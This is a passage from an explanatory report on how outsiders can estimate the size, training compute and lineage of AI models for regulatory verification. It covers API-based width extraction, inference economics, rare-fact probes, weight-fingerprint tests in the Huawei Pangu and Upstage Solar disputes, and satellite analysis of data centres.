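No work on closed models has come closer to verification than this, but outsiders did not do it alone. Carlini's co-authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the team tested only models for which OpenAI had given permission.

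The method relied on two features that let customers see the scores of several candidate tokens and adjust them. After Carlini and colleagues warned the companies, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues had argued that providers should leave the leak open, because customers could use it to check which model they were paying for and whether the provider had quietly changed it. According to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026), most commercial providers now return a score only for the token the model produced and no longer let users adjust scores.

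Ellis and colleagues report that even this restricted access reveals something about a model's size. In tests on 32 open-weight models, their estimates of width were off by 23% on average, and exactly right for four models. For models with more than 3 billion parameters, their estimates of the parameter count were off by about 53% on average when they assumed they knew the true width, and by about 65% when they used their own estimate of it. They needed a median of $4 \times 10^{11}$ tokens for each model, which would cost \$400,000 at \$1 per million. Their largest test model had 30 billion parameters, and the leading closed models are probably many times larger. The parameter estimates also depend partly on response times, and the team had not tested them on the varied hardware that commercial services use. So for now it is unclear how well anyone could measure a leading closed model this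 way.

Even an exact width gives only a rough idea of size. In the standard design that Ellis and colleagues assume, each layer has about $13d^2$ parameters. A model with a width of 4,096 has about 8 billion parameters with 32 layers and more than 18 billion with 80. In a mixture-of-experts model, the developer can add experts without changing the width. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains why outsiders can't just repeat the method on the layers below. In a toy network, Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one inner table, or add units to the layer, without altering any output. No number of questions can distinguish networks that give identical answers. He worked only with toy models, but the reasoning should apply to real ones wherever the inputs leave part of a layer unused.

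A developer could also falsify the measured width, which would matter if a regulator ever relied on it. Carlini and colleagues showed that adding small random signals to GPT-2 Small's last step made the model appear to have a width of 1,024.

### Price and speed

A service has to pay for the chips that generate each answer, and a larger model needs more chip time per token. Epoch AI and others have used this to estimate size, an approach known as inference economics (inference here means running a finished model). Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so in simplified form

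$$N_{\text{active}} \approx \frac{P\,(1-m)}{r} \times \frac{p\,u}{2},$$

where $P$ is the price of a token, $m$ the share of the price that is profit, $r$ the rent of a chip per second, $p$ the chip's peak speed and $u$ its utilisation.

If a service charges \$1 per million tokens, makes no profit, rents H100s at \$2 an hour and runs them at 10% utilisation, the formula gives 90 billion active parameters. The estimate falls to 45 billion if half the price is profit, and rises to 180 billion if the service makes no profit but reaches 20% utilisation. Ordinary guesses about profit and utilisation can therefore change the estimate by a factor of four.

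To estimate a model's size from its price, an analyst has to assume a type of chip, a number format and the efficiency of the provider's software. Providers also process many customers' requests together, which lowers the cost per token but makes each customer wait longer. The speed at which text arrives gives some idea of how many requests share a chip, but only if the analyst knows which chip it is. A company may also sell below cost to win customers, or charge a lot because it has no close competitor. Li (2026) writes in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that the approach has an acknowledged error of a factor of two or more. That seems right for a well-studied service but optimistic when the profit margin is a guess.

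### Rare facts

Li, the chief scientist of a start-up called Pine AI, proposed a different method in April 2026, which estimates a model's size from the number of obscure facts it can state. A model that has learned how to multiply can apply the method to numbers it has never seen, but it can't work out that a particular state park opened in 1980, so it must store that fact in its weights. If general knowledge narrows the year to about 500 candidates, storing the date takes $\log_2 500 \approx 9$ bits. Li cites experiments in which each parameter could store roughly 2 to 4 bits, so the date takes up about two to five parameters, regardless of how the model was trained.

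The facts a model lacks can also help indicate its size. Training text mentions a famous fact thousands of times and an obscure one perhaps twice. Small models retain only the famous facts, while larger models retain more of the obscure ones.

Estimating a model's size from Li's questions might avoid the main weakness of estimates from ordinary benchmark scores, which is that newer models score higher at the same size. Li checked this by comparing open-weight models of equal size and different age. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, scores rose by about 2 percentage points a month. On his own questions they rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

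His test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. An easy one asks for the capital of Norway, and one at the hardest level asks which country contains Tadekho Hill (Canada). He drew most of the harder questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from records of computer scientists' publications. He set the levels using six models of increasing size. A question belongs to a level if that level's model answers it correctly and the next smaller one does not. The revised version of the paper, which covers models released up to June 2026, drops 89 questions that were ambiguous or wrong.

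Li then fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

$$A = 0.159 \log_{10} N + 0.242,$$

where $A$ is the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over the levels, and $N$ is the parameter count in billions. The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.910, meaning that size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. To estimate a closed model, he reads the line backwards. When he left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, the median error was a factor of 1.48. The prediction was within a factor of 2 for 72% of the models, and the 90% band was a factor of 3.2 either way. The line is shallow, so small differences in score matter a lot. One percentage point changes the estimated size by about 16%.

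This gives wide ranges for closed models. Li puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between 1.5 and 15.1 trillion parameters, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 between 1.1 and 11.2 trillion, and Claude Opus 4.8 between 74 and 753 billion. The ranges for the largest models are probably too narrow, because only two of the calibration sizes are around a trillion parameters or more, and the line beyond them is an extrapolation.

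The Opus figure is almost certainly too low. Developers increasingly train models to decline when unsure, and the test counts a refusal as a missing fact. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%, a drop that on the line would correspond to a model about 22 times smaller. Li attributes most of the drop to refusals, since Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the fifth-level questions and the older model refused 15%. He treats his estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds. A developer could also disguise a large model by training it to decline obscure questions. A model that secretly looked up answers online would seem too large, but Li doubts that this is happening now, since no model gets more than about 28% of the hardest questions right.

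### Three sizes for one model

In the first version of the paper, Li estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, and the number spread quickly on social media. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis with Li's code and found two serious problems: about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and the scoring did not match Li's description of it.

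In that version, a model lost a point for each wrong answer, so one that guessed a lot could score below zero on a hard level. The paper said that such scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. Small models guess wrongly more often, so this raised their scores the most and made the line flatter. With a flatter line, the same high score implies a much larger model. Correcting both problems gave an estimate of about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and widened the 90% band from a factor of 3 to a factor of 5.7 either way.

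Li replied that he had produced the paper and code with AI agents in about four days, without any review. He also said the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revised version removes the penalty for wrong answers, so scores can no longer be negative.

| Estimate for GPT-5.5 | Parameters (trillions) | 90% band (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | 9.7 | 3.2 to 29.0 |
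| Sturb and LawrenceC | 1.5 | 0.26 to 8.3 |
| Li, revised version | 4.7 | 1.5 to 15.1 |

Choosing the scoring rule that best fits the open-weight models doesn't determine a closed model's size. Li's revised paper compares many rules, and those with an $R^2$ between 0.905 and 0.936 put GPT-5.5 anywhere from 2.2 to 4.9 trillion parameters. This weakens one commenter's objection to the correction, which was that the original rule, though arbitrary, predicted known sizes better. The choice of rule also changes the order of the models. With no penalty for wrong answers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which almost never declines to answer, looks four times the size of Claude Opus 4.7, which often does. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, both come out at 1.2 trillion.

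Sturb and LawrenceC did not claim that 1.5 trillion was right either. They took the gap as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices, though they considered the underlying idea sound. In every variation they tried, newer models still recalled rare facts no better than older models of the same size. Each spent only 8 to 10 hours finding the errors, using the code and questions that Li had released.

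### Shared wrong answers

Li's questions can also suggest whether two models share an origin, which can affect whether California's law covers the later one. Two models may both answer a rare-fact question correctly because they were trained on the same page, but they are less likely to give the same wrong founding year for a museum by coincidence. Li takes the rare-fact questions that both models got wrong, ignoring refusals, and calculates how often they gave the same wrong answer. The median for pairs of models from different companies is zero, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time. Li takes 30% or more as a sign that two models have the same underlying weights, 10 to 30% to mean that one was probably developed from the other or both from a common ancestor, and less than 10% as a sign of separate training.

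Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same wrong answer on eight of the nine questions that both got wrong (89%), which is consistent with Anthropic's description of 4.1 as an update made by further training. But nine questions is a small sample. Across the pairs of successive versions that Li compared, the number of questions that both models got wrong ranged from 7 to 71, and he calls the individual verdicts suggestive.

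Comparisons between companies are weaker still. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 shared 8 of 21 wrong answers (38%), perhaps because one developer trained on the other's output or because both models learned from the same erroneous web pages. Sturb and LawrenceC add that the grading software favours Anthropic's habit of citing supporting details. This could change which answers count as wrong and so distort the comparisons. If one company were accused of copying another's model, this test could justify investigating further but could not settle the accusation. Analysts who have both models' weights can use more direct tests.

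### From size to training compute

None of these methods measures how many tokens the developer trained on, which the training-compute formula, $C \approx 6NT$, needs as well as the model's size. The formula also uses active parameters for $N$, while Li found that the score on rare facts follows total parameters. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters gave an $R^2$ of 0.67 and active parameters 0.41. Sturb and LawrenceC think this overstates the difference, because the active counts cluster between about 10 and 40 billion, leaving little variation to explain. In the first version of the test, the median error was a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with active ones. An analyst who uses Li's estimate of total parameters still has to guess what share of them is active.

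Take his revised estimate for GPT-5.5, and suppose that the model has the same active share as DeepSeek-V3, 5.5%, and that OpenAI trained it on 30 trillion tokens, about twice DeepSeek's number. Both assumptions are only for illustration. Then

$$C \approx 6 \times (0.055 \times 4.7 \times 10^{12}) \times (3 \times 10^{13}) \approx 4.7 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}.$$

If the errors in the three inputs are independent, the factors combine as

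$$\log k = \sqrt{(\log k_N)^2 + (\log k_a)^2 + (\log k_T)^2},$$

where $k_N$, $k_a$ and $k_T$ are the 90% factors for total size, active share and tokens. Li's band gives $k_N = 3.2$. Suppose the active share is known to within a factor of 2.

| Token count known to within | Combined 90% factor | Range for GPT-5.5 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| exactly | 3.9 | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ to $1.8 \times 10^{26}$ |
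| a factor of 3 | 5.7 | $8 \times 10^{24}$ to $2.7 \times 10^{26}$ |
| a factor of 10 | 14 | $3 \times 10^{24}$ to $7 \times 10^{26}$ |

If the token count is known to within a factor of 3, the range runs from below the EU's threshold to nearly three times California's, and the model has about a 24% chance of exceeding California's threshold. On Epoch AI's scale, the estimate would be too uncertain for "Confident" but would qualify as "Likely". If every parameter were active, the central estimate would be 18 times higher, at $8.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which is above all three ranges.

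Price and speed may be the better starting point for estimating compute, because they can be used to estimate active parameters directly. If that method's twofold error were a true 90% band, and the token count were known to within a factor of 3, the combined error would be a factor of about 3.7. All of these figures cover only pretraining, not reinforcement learning.

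## What can outsiders prove from published model weights?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters exactly. The configuration file that comes with the weights gives the number of layers, the width, the vocabulary size and, for a mixture-of-experts model, how many experts process each token.

Published weights contain almost no record of the training run. Further training doesn't add parameters, so a model trained on 1 trillion tokens takes up exactly as much disk space as the same model trained on 100 trillion. For a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters, the formula $C \approx 6NT$ gives $2.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in the first case and $2.2 \times 10^{25}$ in the second. Such a model crosses the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP at about 45 trillion tokens, three times the number DeepSeek reported, and the weights don't show whether training passed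 that point.

The weights also don't show which chips trained the model, or when. Training can't have ended before the most recent event the model can describe, but it may have ended later, because a developer can train on old text at any time. Failed and discarded runs leave no trace in the final model.

Even the parameter count can mislead, because a developer can make a small model by pruning a larger one, which means cutting parts out of it. Lineage is the one part of a model's history that analysts can recover fairly well from its weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) traced each layer of Meta's small Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, to particular layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. An analyst who put a small model's parameter count into the formula would miss the compute Meta used to train the larger one, which a law like California's would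 count.

### Why copies resemble their originals

A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random weights. If two teams train the same design on the same text but start with different random weights, their models may behave alike even though the individual weights are unrelated. Fine-tuning starts with trained weights and changes most of them only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy's weights stay close to the original's.

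A square matrix in a model with a width of 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries, which gives the comparison a lot of data. If two such matrices were random and unrelated, the correlation between their entries would typically be within $1/\sqrt{16.8 \times 10^6} \approx 0.00024$ of zero. A correlation of 0.1 would be about 400 times larger than that.

Real weights are not purely random, and models with similar designs can share patterns without a common ancestor. In *AWM*, a paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used REEF, an older test that compares the internal activity of two models, on models that different teams had trained separately. REEF rated the 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA 96.2% similar, a score that could be mistaken for proof of copying. Analysts therefore need to run the same test on models they know to be unrelated,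 as a baseline, and check how far the suspect pair's score falls outside the range of those results.

The number of unrelated models available for comparison limits how strong a conclusion can be. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, point out that with $n$ such models, the smallest p-value an analyst can report is $1/(n+1)$. They had seven independent models with the same design as Llama 2, so their p-value could not be lower than 12.5%. Reaching 1% would have required 99, and few designs have close to that many independent versions.

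### Recent lineage tests

Shuffling a copied model's neurons can hide the copying better than fine-tuning does. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so shuffling them along with their connections makes the file look very different without changing the model's answers. In some designs, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out also leaves the answers unchanged. Thakur and Khoury shuffled the neurons in the official instruction-tuned versions of four well-known models, and a simple entry-by-entry comparison with the originals lost more than 93% of its signal.

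Zeng and colleagues first undo the shuffling. Their software matches the columns of the two models' token tables, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, to find any reordering or change of sign. It then compares the models on two of the matrices they use to decide which earlier tokens matter for the next one, using a measure that stays the same when a matrix is rotated or rescaled. The similarity score is the average over all layers.

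They tested this on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models. The related pairs included ten for each of six kinds of modification, among them pruning and "upcycling", in which a developer turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and trains it further. No unrelated pair scored above 1.5%, and every related pair scored higher than every unrelated one. Fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 mostly scored above 99%. The hardest case was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had made by pruning, which still scored 12 standard deviations above the average unrelated pair.

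A test that makes no errors in 90 pairs may still have an error rate above zero. If the true rate of false matches were $p$ and the pairs were independent, the chance of seeing none would be $(1-p)^{90}$, which stays above 5% for any $p$ up to about 3.3%. The pairs are also not independent, since all 90 come from two groups of ten models. The wide gap between the two sets of scores is better evidence than the absence of errors.

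Thakur and Khoury use a different calculation that makes it unnecessary to undo the shuffling. Each layer has one matrix, $W_{\text{in}}$, that feeds a set of neurons and another, $W_{\text{out}}$, that carries their results back. If a cheat shuffles the neurons with a reordering $P$, the product of the two matrices stays the same:

$$(W_{\text{out}}P^{\top})(P\,W_{\text{in}}) = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}} = M.$$

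Training tends to strengthen the diagonal of $M$, which makes the products from any two trained models somewhat similar. The analysts therefore subtract the average diagonal value before comparing, a step called centring. In their tests on small language models, centring cut the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015. The table shows their results beside those of Zeng and colleagues.

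| What happened to the original | Zeng and colleagues | Thakur and Khoury (1 = identical, about 0 = unrelated) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Detected 10 of 10 | 0.980 on average |
| Long further training | Detected 10 of 10, after up to 5.5 trillion tokens | 0.336 for CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 with much extra training on code |
| Pruning | Detected 10 of 10 | 0.855 or more with up to 70% of weights removed |
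| Merging with an unrelated model | Not among the six kinds | Score rises with the share that comes from the original |
| Distillation | Not among the six kinds | 0.002, the same as unrelated models |
| Shuffling neurons | Matching step reverses it | No change |

Most of the second set of results comes from models with about 30 million parameters, and the merging result comes from even smaller networks. The evidence from full-size models consists of three descendants of Llama 2, which scored 0.336 or more, and seven unrelated models, which scored 0.0004 or less.

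Weight comparisons can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers. The new model starts from its own random weights and copies none from the existing one, so the similarity score is correctly near zero. A government that accuses a company of distilling another's model can't use a weight comparison as evidence.

A skilled cheat might also defeat the tests by training directly against them. Thakur and Khoury adjusted a small network to lower its lineage score while keeping its answers as close as possible to the original's. Lowering the score to the level of an unrelated model raised the network's error by only 1.5%, while pushing it clearly below that level raised the error by 12%. These figures may not hold for a large language model, but a 1.5% increase would do little to deter cheating. Cruder methods may fail. *Independence Tests for Language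 Models* reports that its tests still detected the relationship after researchers retrained entire layers from scratch.

Both scores are symmetric, so they can establish that two models are related, but not which came first or whether both descend from a third. Release dates usually settle this for public models. When they don't, *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that uses a third member of the same family. Fine-tuning moves each child away from the parent in its own direction, so the directions from the parent to two of its children are roughly at a right angle. The directions from one child to the parent and to the other child are closer together, about 45° apart if both children moved equally far. The parent is therefore the model with the larger angle between its directions to the other two. This method gave the right answer for 95.3% of parent-child pairs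 in a collection of 176 models. The correct answers came from developers' own declarations on the sharing site Hugging Face, so a dishonest declaration would have counted as the truth.

### Pangu Pro MoE

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on 30 June 2025. It said it had trained the model on its own Ascend chips. The claim mattered because a large model trained from scratch on Ascend would show that Huawei could do without American hardware.

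Within days a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that the model was an upcycled copy of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), the group's paper, lists six authors and no affiliation except the group itself. For each layer, the group calculated the standard deviation of each of four attention matrices, which measures how widely a matrix's entries are spread. That reduces a 48-layer model to four lists of 48 numbers. The group then scaled the lists to a common mean and spread and calculated the correlation between the two models' lists.

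Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 for the four matrices, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs in the study were between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also showed that its curves stayed nearly the same in known cases of fine-tuning and in one known case of upcycling. It found that Pangu and Qwen also matched in their feed-forward matrices, the other main component of each layer.

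Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. According to The Decoder, it said it had trained the model from scratch and had not continued training another company's model. The lab also said it had used other developers' open-source code in line with the usual standards, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Shared code could explain why two models have the same unusual design features, but it wouldn't by itself make the numbers in their weights match.

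HonestAGI's paper had disappeared from GitHub, the code-sharing site, by the time The Decoder reported the denial. A user, sweetsky123, afterwards posted a copy, *LLM-Fingerprint*, that includes the group's later additions. These report matching patterns in the normalisation weights and in the bias terms, small constants that Qwen's early generations added in a place where most other open models have none. Because these terms are rare, the match is more striking, but there are also few unrelated models to compare it with.

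The same page describes accounts from purported insiders. Some people claimed in the repository's discussion threads that Huawei's team had trained on test questions and had changed the model's vocabulary, which HonestAGI took as an attempt to hide the copying. Others who said they were on the team wrote privately to HonestAGI, backing the accusation and adding that an unreleased model, Pangu Ultra MoE, closely resembled DeepSeek-V3. HonestAGI said it could confirm neither their identities nor the claim about the unreleased model. The South China Morning Post also covered the dispute in *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags*, though Alibaba owns the newspaper.

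There are several reasons to doubt that a correlation of 0.927 proves copying. The measure discards nearly all the information in the weights. Chance correlations between two unrelated lists of 48 numbers are typically around 0.14 in size, compared with 0.00024 for full matrices, and they are larger if neighbouring layers have similar values, as HonestAGI's own method assumes. The baseline was also limited, since 12 of the 14 models listed in the paper's main set belong to the Qwen or Llama families. Separately trained Qwen models reached correlations of up to 0.9 with each other.

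Zeng and colleagues later tested the measure on more models. With a threshold that admitted at most 1% of unrelated pairs, it detected 45 of their 60 related pairs. It detected every fine-tuned copy, but only 8 of 10 upcycled models and 3 of 10 that had gone through long further training. Pangu is alleged to have gone through both upcycling and long further training. Unrelated models' scores also varied so much that the fine-tuned copies averaged only about 1.5 standard deviations above the unrelated mean, compared with about 354 on Zeng and colleagues' own test. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, found that the measure's scores for unrelated models overlap with its scores for models of different sizes from the same series, so it may partly detect a shared training recipe.

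HonestAGI's argument about robustness is also circular. According to its documentation, Huawei trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, and the paper presents the remaining resemblance as proof that the fingerprint withstands that much training. This assumes that Pangu started as a copy, which is the point in dispute.

None of this clears Huawei, and whether Pangu Pro MoE began as a copy of Qwen remains unsettled. A measure that detects three-quarters of copies while rarely flagging unrelated pairs is useful for screening, and matches in so many parts of the model would justify a closer look. But the paper went much further, raising fabrication and academic misconduct and speculating about Huawei's motives. Both sets of weights have been public, so outsiders could apply a stronger test. A clear match would be hard for Huawei to explain. A score near zero would be less conclusive, because Zeng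 and colleagues tested models with at most 5.5 trillion tokens of further training, less than half of what Huawei reported.

### Solar Open 100B

A similar accusation in South Korea ended differently. In January 2026 the head of the Korean company Sionic AI reported that certain weights in Solar Open 100B, a model from the Korean developer Upstage, were 96.8% similar to those in GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. He concluded that Upstage had built its model from Z.ai's.

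The weights in question belong to LayerNorm, a step that keeps the numbers passing between layers at a steady scale. LayerNorm has one multiplier for each position in the model's width, so in a model with 100 billion parameters these weights are a tiny fraction of the total. The multipliers in a typical model are positive and cluster around a common value, and for lists like that the usual measure, cosine similarity, is high whatever the models' history:

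$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum b_i^2}}.$$

The lists $a = (0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2)$ and $b = (1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 1.2)$ have a cosine similarity of $5.0/5.1$, or 98%, but they are uncorrelated. Both have a mean of 1, and after subtracting it, the products of the remaining differences add up to exactly zero. The 98% comes entirely from the entries of both lists being close to 1. More generally, two unrelated lists whose entries vary by a fraction $v$ around their mean have a similarity of about $1/(1+v^2)$. A variation of about 18% gives 96.8%.

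Subtracting the mean, the same idea as Thakur and Khoury's centring, left the correlation near 1.0 for a true derivative but reduced it to near 0 for an unrelated model. The reported 96.8% was therefore no evidence that Upstage had copied anything. A comparison with one or two unrelated models would have exposed the problem before the accusation was published.

Upstage disputed the statistics and also opened its training records at a public session. The head of Sionic AI apologised, and the dispute lasted only a few days.

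The records probably mattered more than the corrected statistics. Centring showed that one piece of evidence was worthless, but another comparison might still have revealed copying. Records of the training run address the accusation more directly, because a model that began from random numbers has an early history that a copied one lacks. A developer could forge such records, but it would have to make them consistent with one another and with the published weights. Huawei answered HonestAGI with a statement, which gave outsiders nothing new to examine. The cases also differ in other ways. The Korean accuser was a named executive with a reputation to protect, while HonestAGI's members were effectively anonymous, and his measure failed more obviously than theirs. Still, an accused developer that has kept its records can settle the dispute, which outsiders may never be able to do with only the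 weights.

### Weights as evidence of an undeclared run

No established method appears to infer training compute from weights alone, and none of the lineage tests is designed to. Lineage scores fall with further training, which is the closest thing to a clue. In Zeng and colleagues' data, the model with the most further training, 5.5 trillion tokens, was the weakest match in its group. But two Google models, each trained on 500 billion extra tokens, differed considerably in their distance from their originals, and three descendants of Llama 2 with 520, 620 and 700 billion extra tokens were almost equally far from theirs. Analysts could not turn such a score into a token count. Even if they could, the count would cover only the training since the copy, not the much larger run before it.

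A developer that hid a training run would probably keep the weights private too. If it sold access to the model, outsiders could still compare the model's answers with those of another model. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make such comparisons with a stated error rate in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, but only for models of up to 3 billion parameters.

Published weights could still help to expose an undeclared run indirectly. Suppose that State B, which has reported no run above $10^{26}$ FLOP, releases a model with 2 trillion active parameters. By the formula, training that model would exceed the limit if it used more than about 8.3 trillion tokens. DeepSeek reported using more tokens than that to train a model with a fiftieth as many active parameters. B could reply that it had only fine-tuned someone else's model. If lineage tests then found no match with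 any public model, B's explanation would fail unless it could name an unpublished ancestor, which somebody must also have trained. The analysts would have shown that a large run had probably taken place, but they would need other evidence to establish who carried it out and where.

Tests can also undermine a developer's claim that it trained a model from scratch, in which case the compute used to train the original model may count toward a legal total. Results that match the declared lineage are weaker evidence. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* compares Nvidia's Nemotron models with Alibaba's Qwen series and treats its similarity scores as consistent with the documented lineage, not as an independent reconstruction of how the models were made.

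## What can satellite images and public records show about where models are trained?

The chips used in a large training run turn almost all their electricity into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. At most AI data centres, the cooling equipment stands on the roof or along the walls, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of large sites from these photographs, permits and company statements. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes the public hub it launched in November 2025 with 13 American sites. A year later, Epoch AI's *Data centers* listed 99 sites. Their computing equipment could draw 15.7 GW, and cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

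### From a photograph to a chip count

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts usually learn of a site from news reports, company announcements, other databases or social media, rather than from satellite images. After a *New York Times* article alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they searched satellite images of one county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings there because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They also find sites by accident, as when they noticed Amazon and Microsoft sites while studying a Meta site in Ohio.

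A warehouse can have a similar roof to a data centre, so analysts look for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, in which each pixel covers ten metres, are good enough to date land clearing and new roofs. Counting fans requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

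The analysts then convert the cooling equipment into power. They compared the specifications of several hundred cooling products and found that a unit's capacity can be predicted fairly well from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which the model predicts 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit gives the nominal water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's standard conversions, that is

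$$\frac{144{,}480}{3} \times 4{,}396 \text{ W} \approx 212 \text{ MW}.$$

The cooling also has to remove heat from lighting and power supplies, so the power of the computing equipment alone (the IT power) is somewhat lower:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}.$$

The next step, from power to chips, needs the type of chip, which no satellite can see. Sometimes the owner announces it. Otherwise Epoch AI uses its estimates of which companies bought which chips, and assumes that a chip goes into service three months after its sale. It would assume, for instance, that a Microsoft site which opened by the second quarter of 2025 contains Nvidia's B200. The number of chips $n$ and the capacity in H100-equivalents then follow from

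$$n = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{chip power} \times \text{overheads}}, \qquad \text{H100e} = \frac{n \times s}{1.979 \times 10^{15}},$$

where the overheads cover the rest of the server and the networking, and $s$ is the chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations a second. The H100's own 8-bit speed is the divisor, and it is twice the chip's 16-bit speed.

| Step | Main evidence | Error that Epoch AI states |
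|---|---|---|
| Finding sites | News, announcements, databases, images | Hub covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% band 30 to 79%) |
| Cooling equipment to power | Type, number and size of units | Up to a factor of 2 from product specifications; 77 to 118% of reference values in practice |
| IT power, all evidence together | Cooling, permits, chip counts, company statements | Within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time |
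| Power to chips | Owner's statements or estimated purchases | No general figure |
| Chips to H100-equivalents | Manufacturers' data sheets | No general figure; simple arithmetic if the chip is known |

The 77 to 118% range probably makes Epoch's model look more accurate than it is. The largest error was higher at first, and Epoch's analysts then tuned the model partly on the same reference data. Some of the reference values are also estimates. Still, if the errors are lognormal and 80% of sites are within a factor of 1.4, then 90% are within a factor of about 1.5. That is far tighter than the factor of 3 required to label a training-compute estimate "Confident".

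The missing figure for the chip step matters more, because computing capacity per megawatt depends on the chips. By Epoch AI's numbers, Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site in the hub, has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, while a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, which uses less efficient chips, has about 480. An analyst who got the power right but the chips wrong could misjudge a site's computing capacity by a factor of about 2.5.

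Permits and public statements help to catch mistakes. Data centres usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often lists the number of generators and the power of each, and sometimes includes the building plans. For one of the buildings at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch's analysts had six estimates of total power, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147. When they applied the cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it gave 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The analysts caught the error because it was so large, and they might well have missed one of 40%.

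Company statements are a less independent check. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an entry in which Epoch concluded that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were running at one site. Epoch based this on turbines that looked connected and on earlier posts by Elon Musk, whose company owned the site. The images supported the claim that the site had power, but the chip count came largely from Musk.

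### Huawei's site at Horinger

Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is a useful test of the method because China publishes fewer permits and Huawei does not use Nvidia's chips there. Finding the site took no detective work, since Huawei had announced it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the construction from successive images:

| Date | What the analysts concluded | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
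|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Oct 2023 | Land clearing begins after an official ceremony | 0 | 0 |
| 24 Feb 2025 | Building 1 is structurally complete, and Building 4 lacks only some cooling towers | 0 | 0 |
| 11 June 2025 | Building 1 is running | 42 | 19,000 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | Vapour rises above Building 1, while a crane still stands over Building 4 | 42 | 19,000 |
| 12 May 2026 | Building 4 is running | 87 | 41,000 |
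| 18 Aug 2026 | Building 5 is running | 170 | 81,000 |

The main sign that a building was running was a coloured smear on some of its fans. Many satellites record the colours a fraction of a second apart, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each colour. At Building 4, the analysts also saw parked cars. They left out a third zone of the site because it lacks the dense cooling that AI chips need.

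Epoch's figures of November 2026 describe the site as it was in August. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* gives part of the calculation behind them. Epoch AI put the four densely cooled buildings, one of them not yet running, at 286 MW. The substation could supply 304 MW and the backup generators 230 MW, so the three rough measures agree reasonably well. For the three buildings in use, Epoch AI estimated about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 76% of an H100's performance, so the newer chips account for nearly all of the 81,000 H100-equivalents.

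The published 170 MW also assumes the buildings are only partly full. Epoch AI multiplied their capacity by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the whole Horinger development zone. (The chip's relative performance is also 76%, by coincidence.) Photographs of the roof can't show how full Huawei's own halls are. If they were full, the site would have about 224 MW and 107,000 H100-equivalents. If they were emptier than the rest of the zone, it would have less than the published figure.

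### What Horinger could have trained

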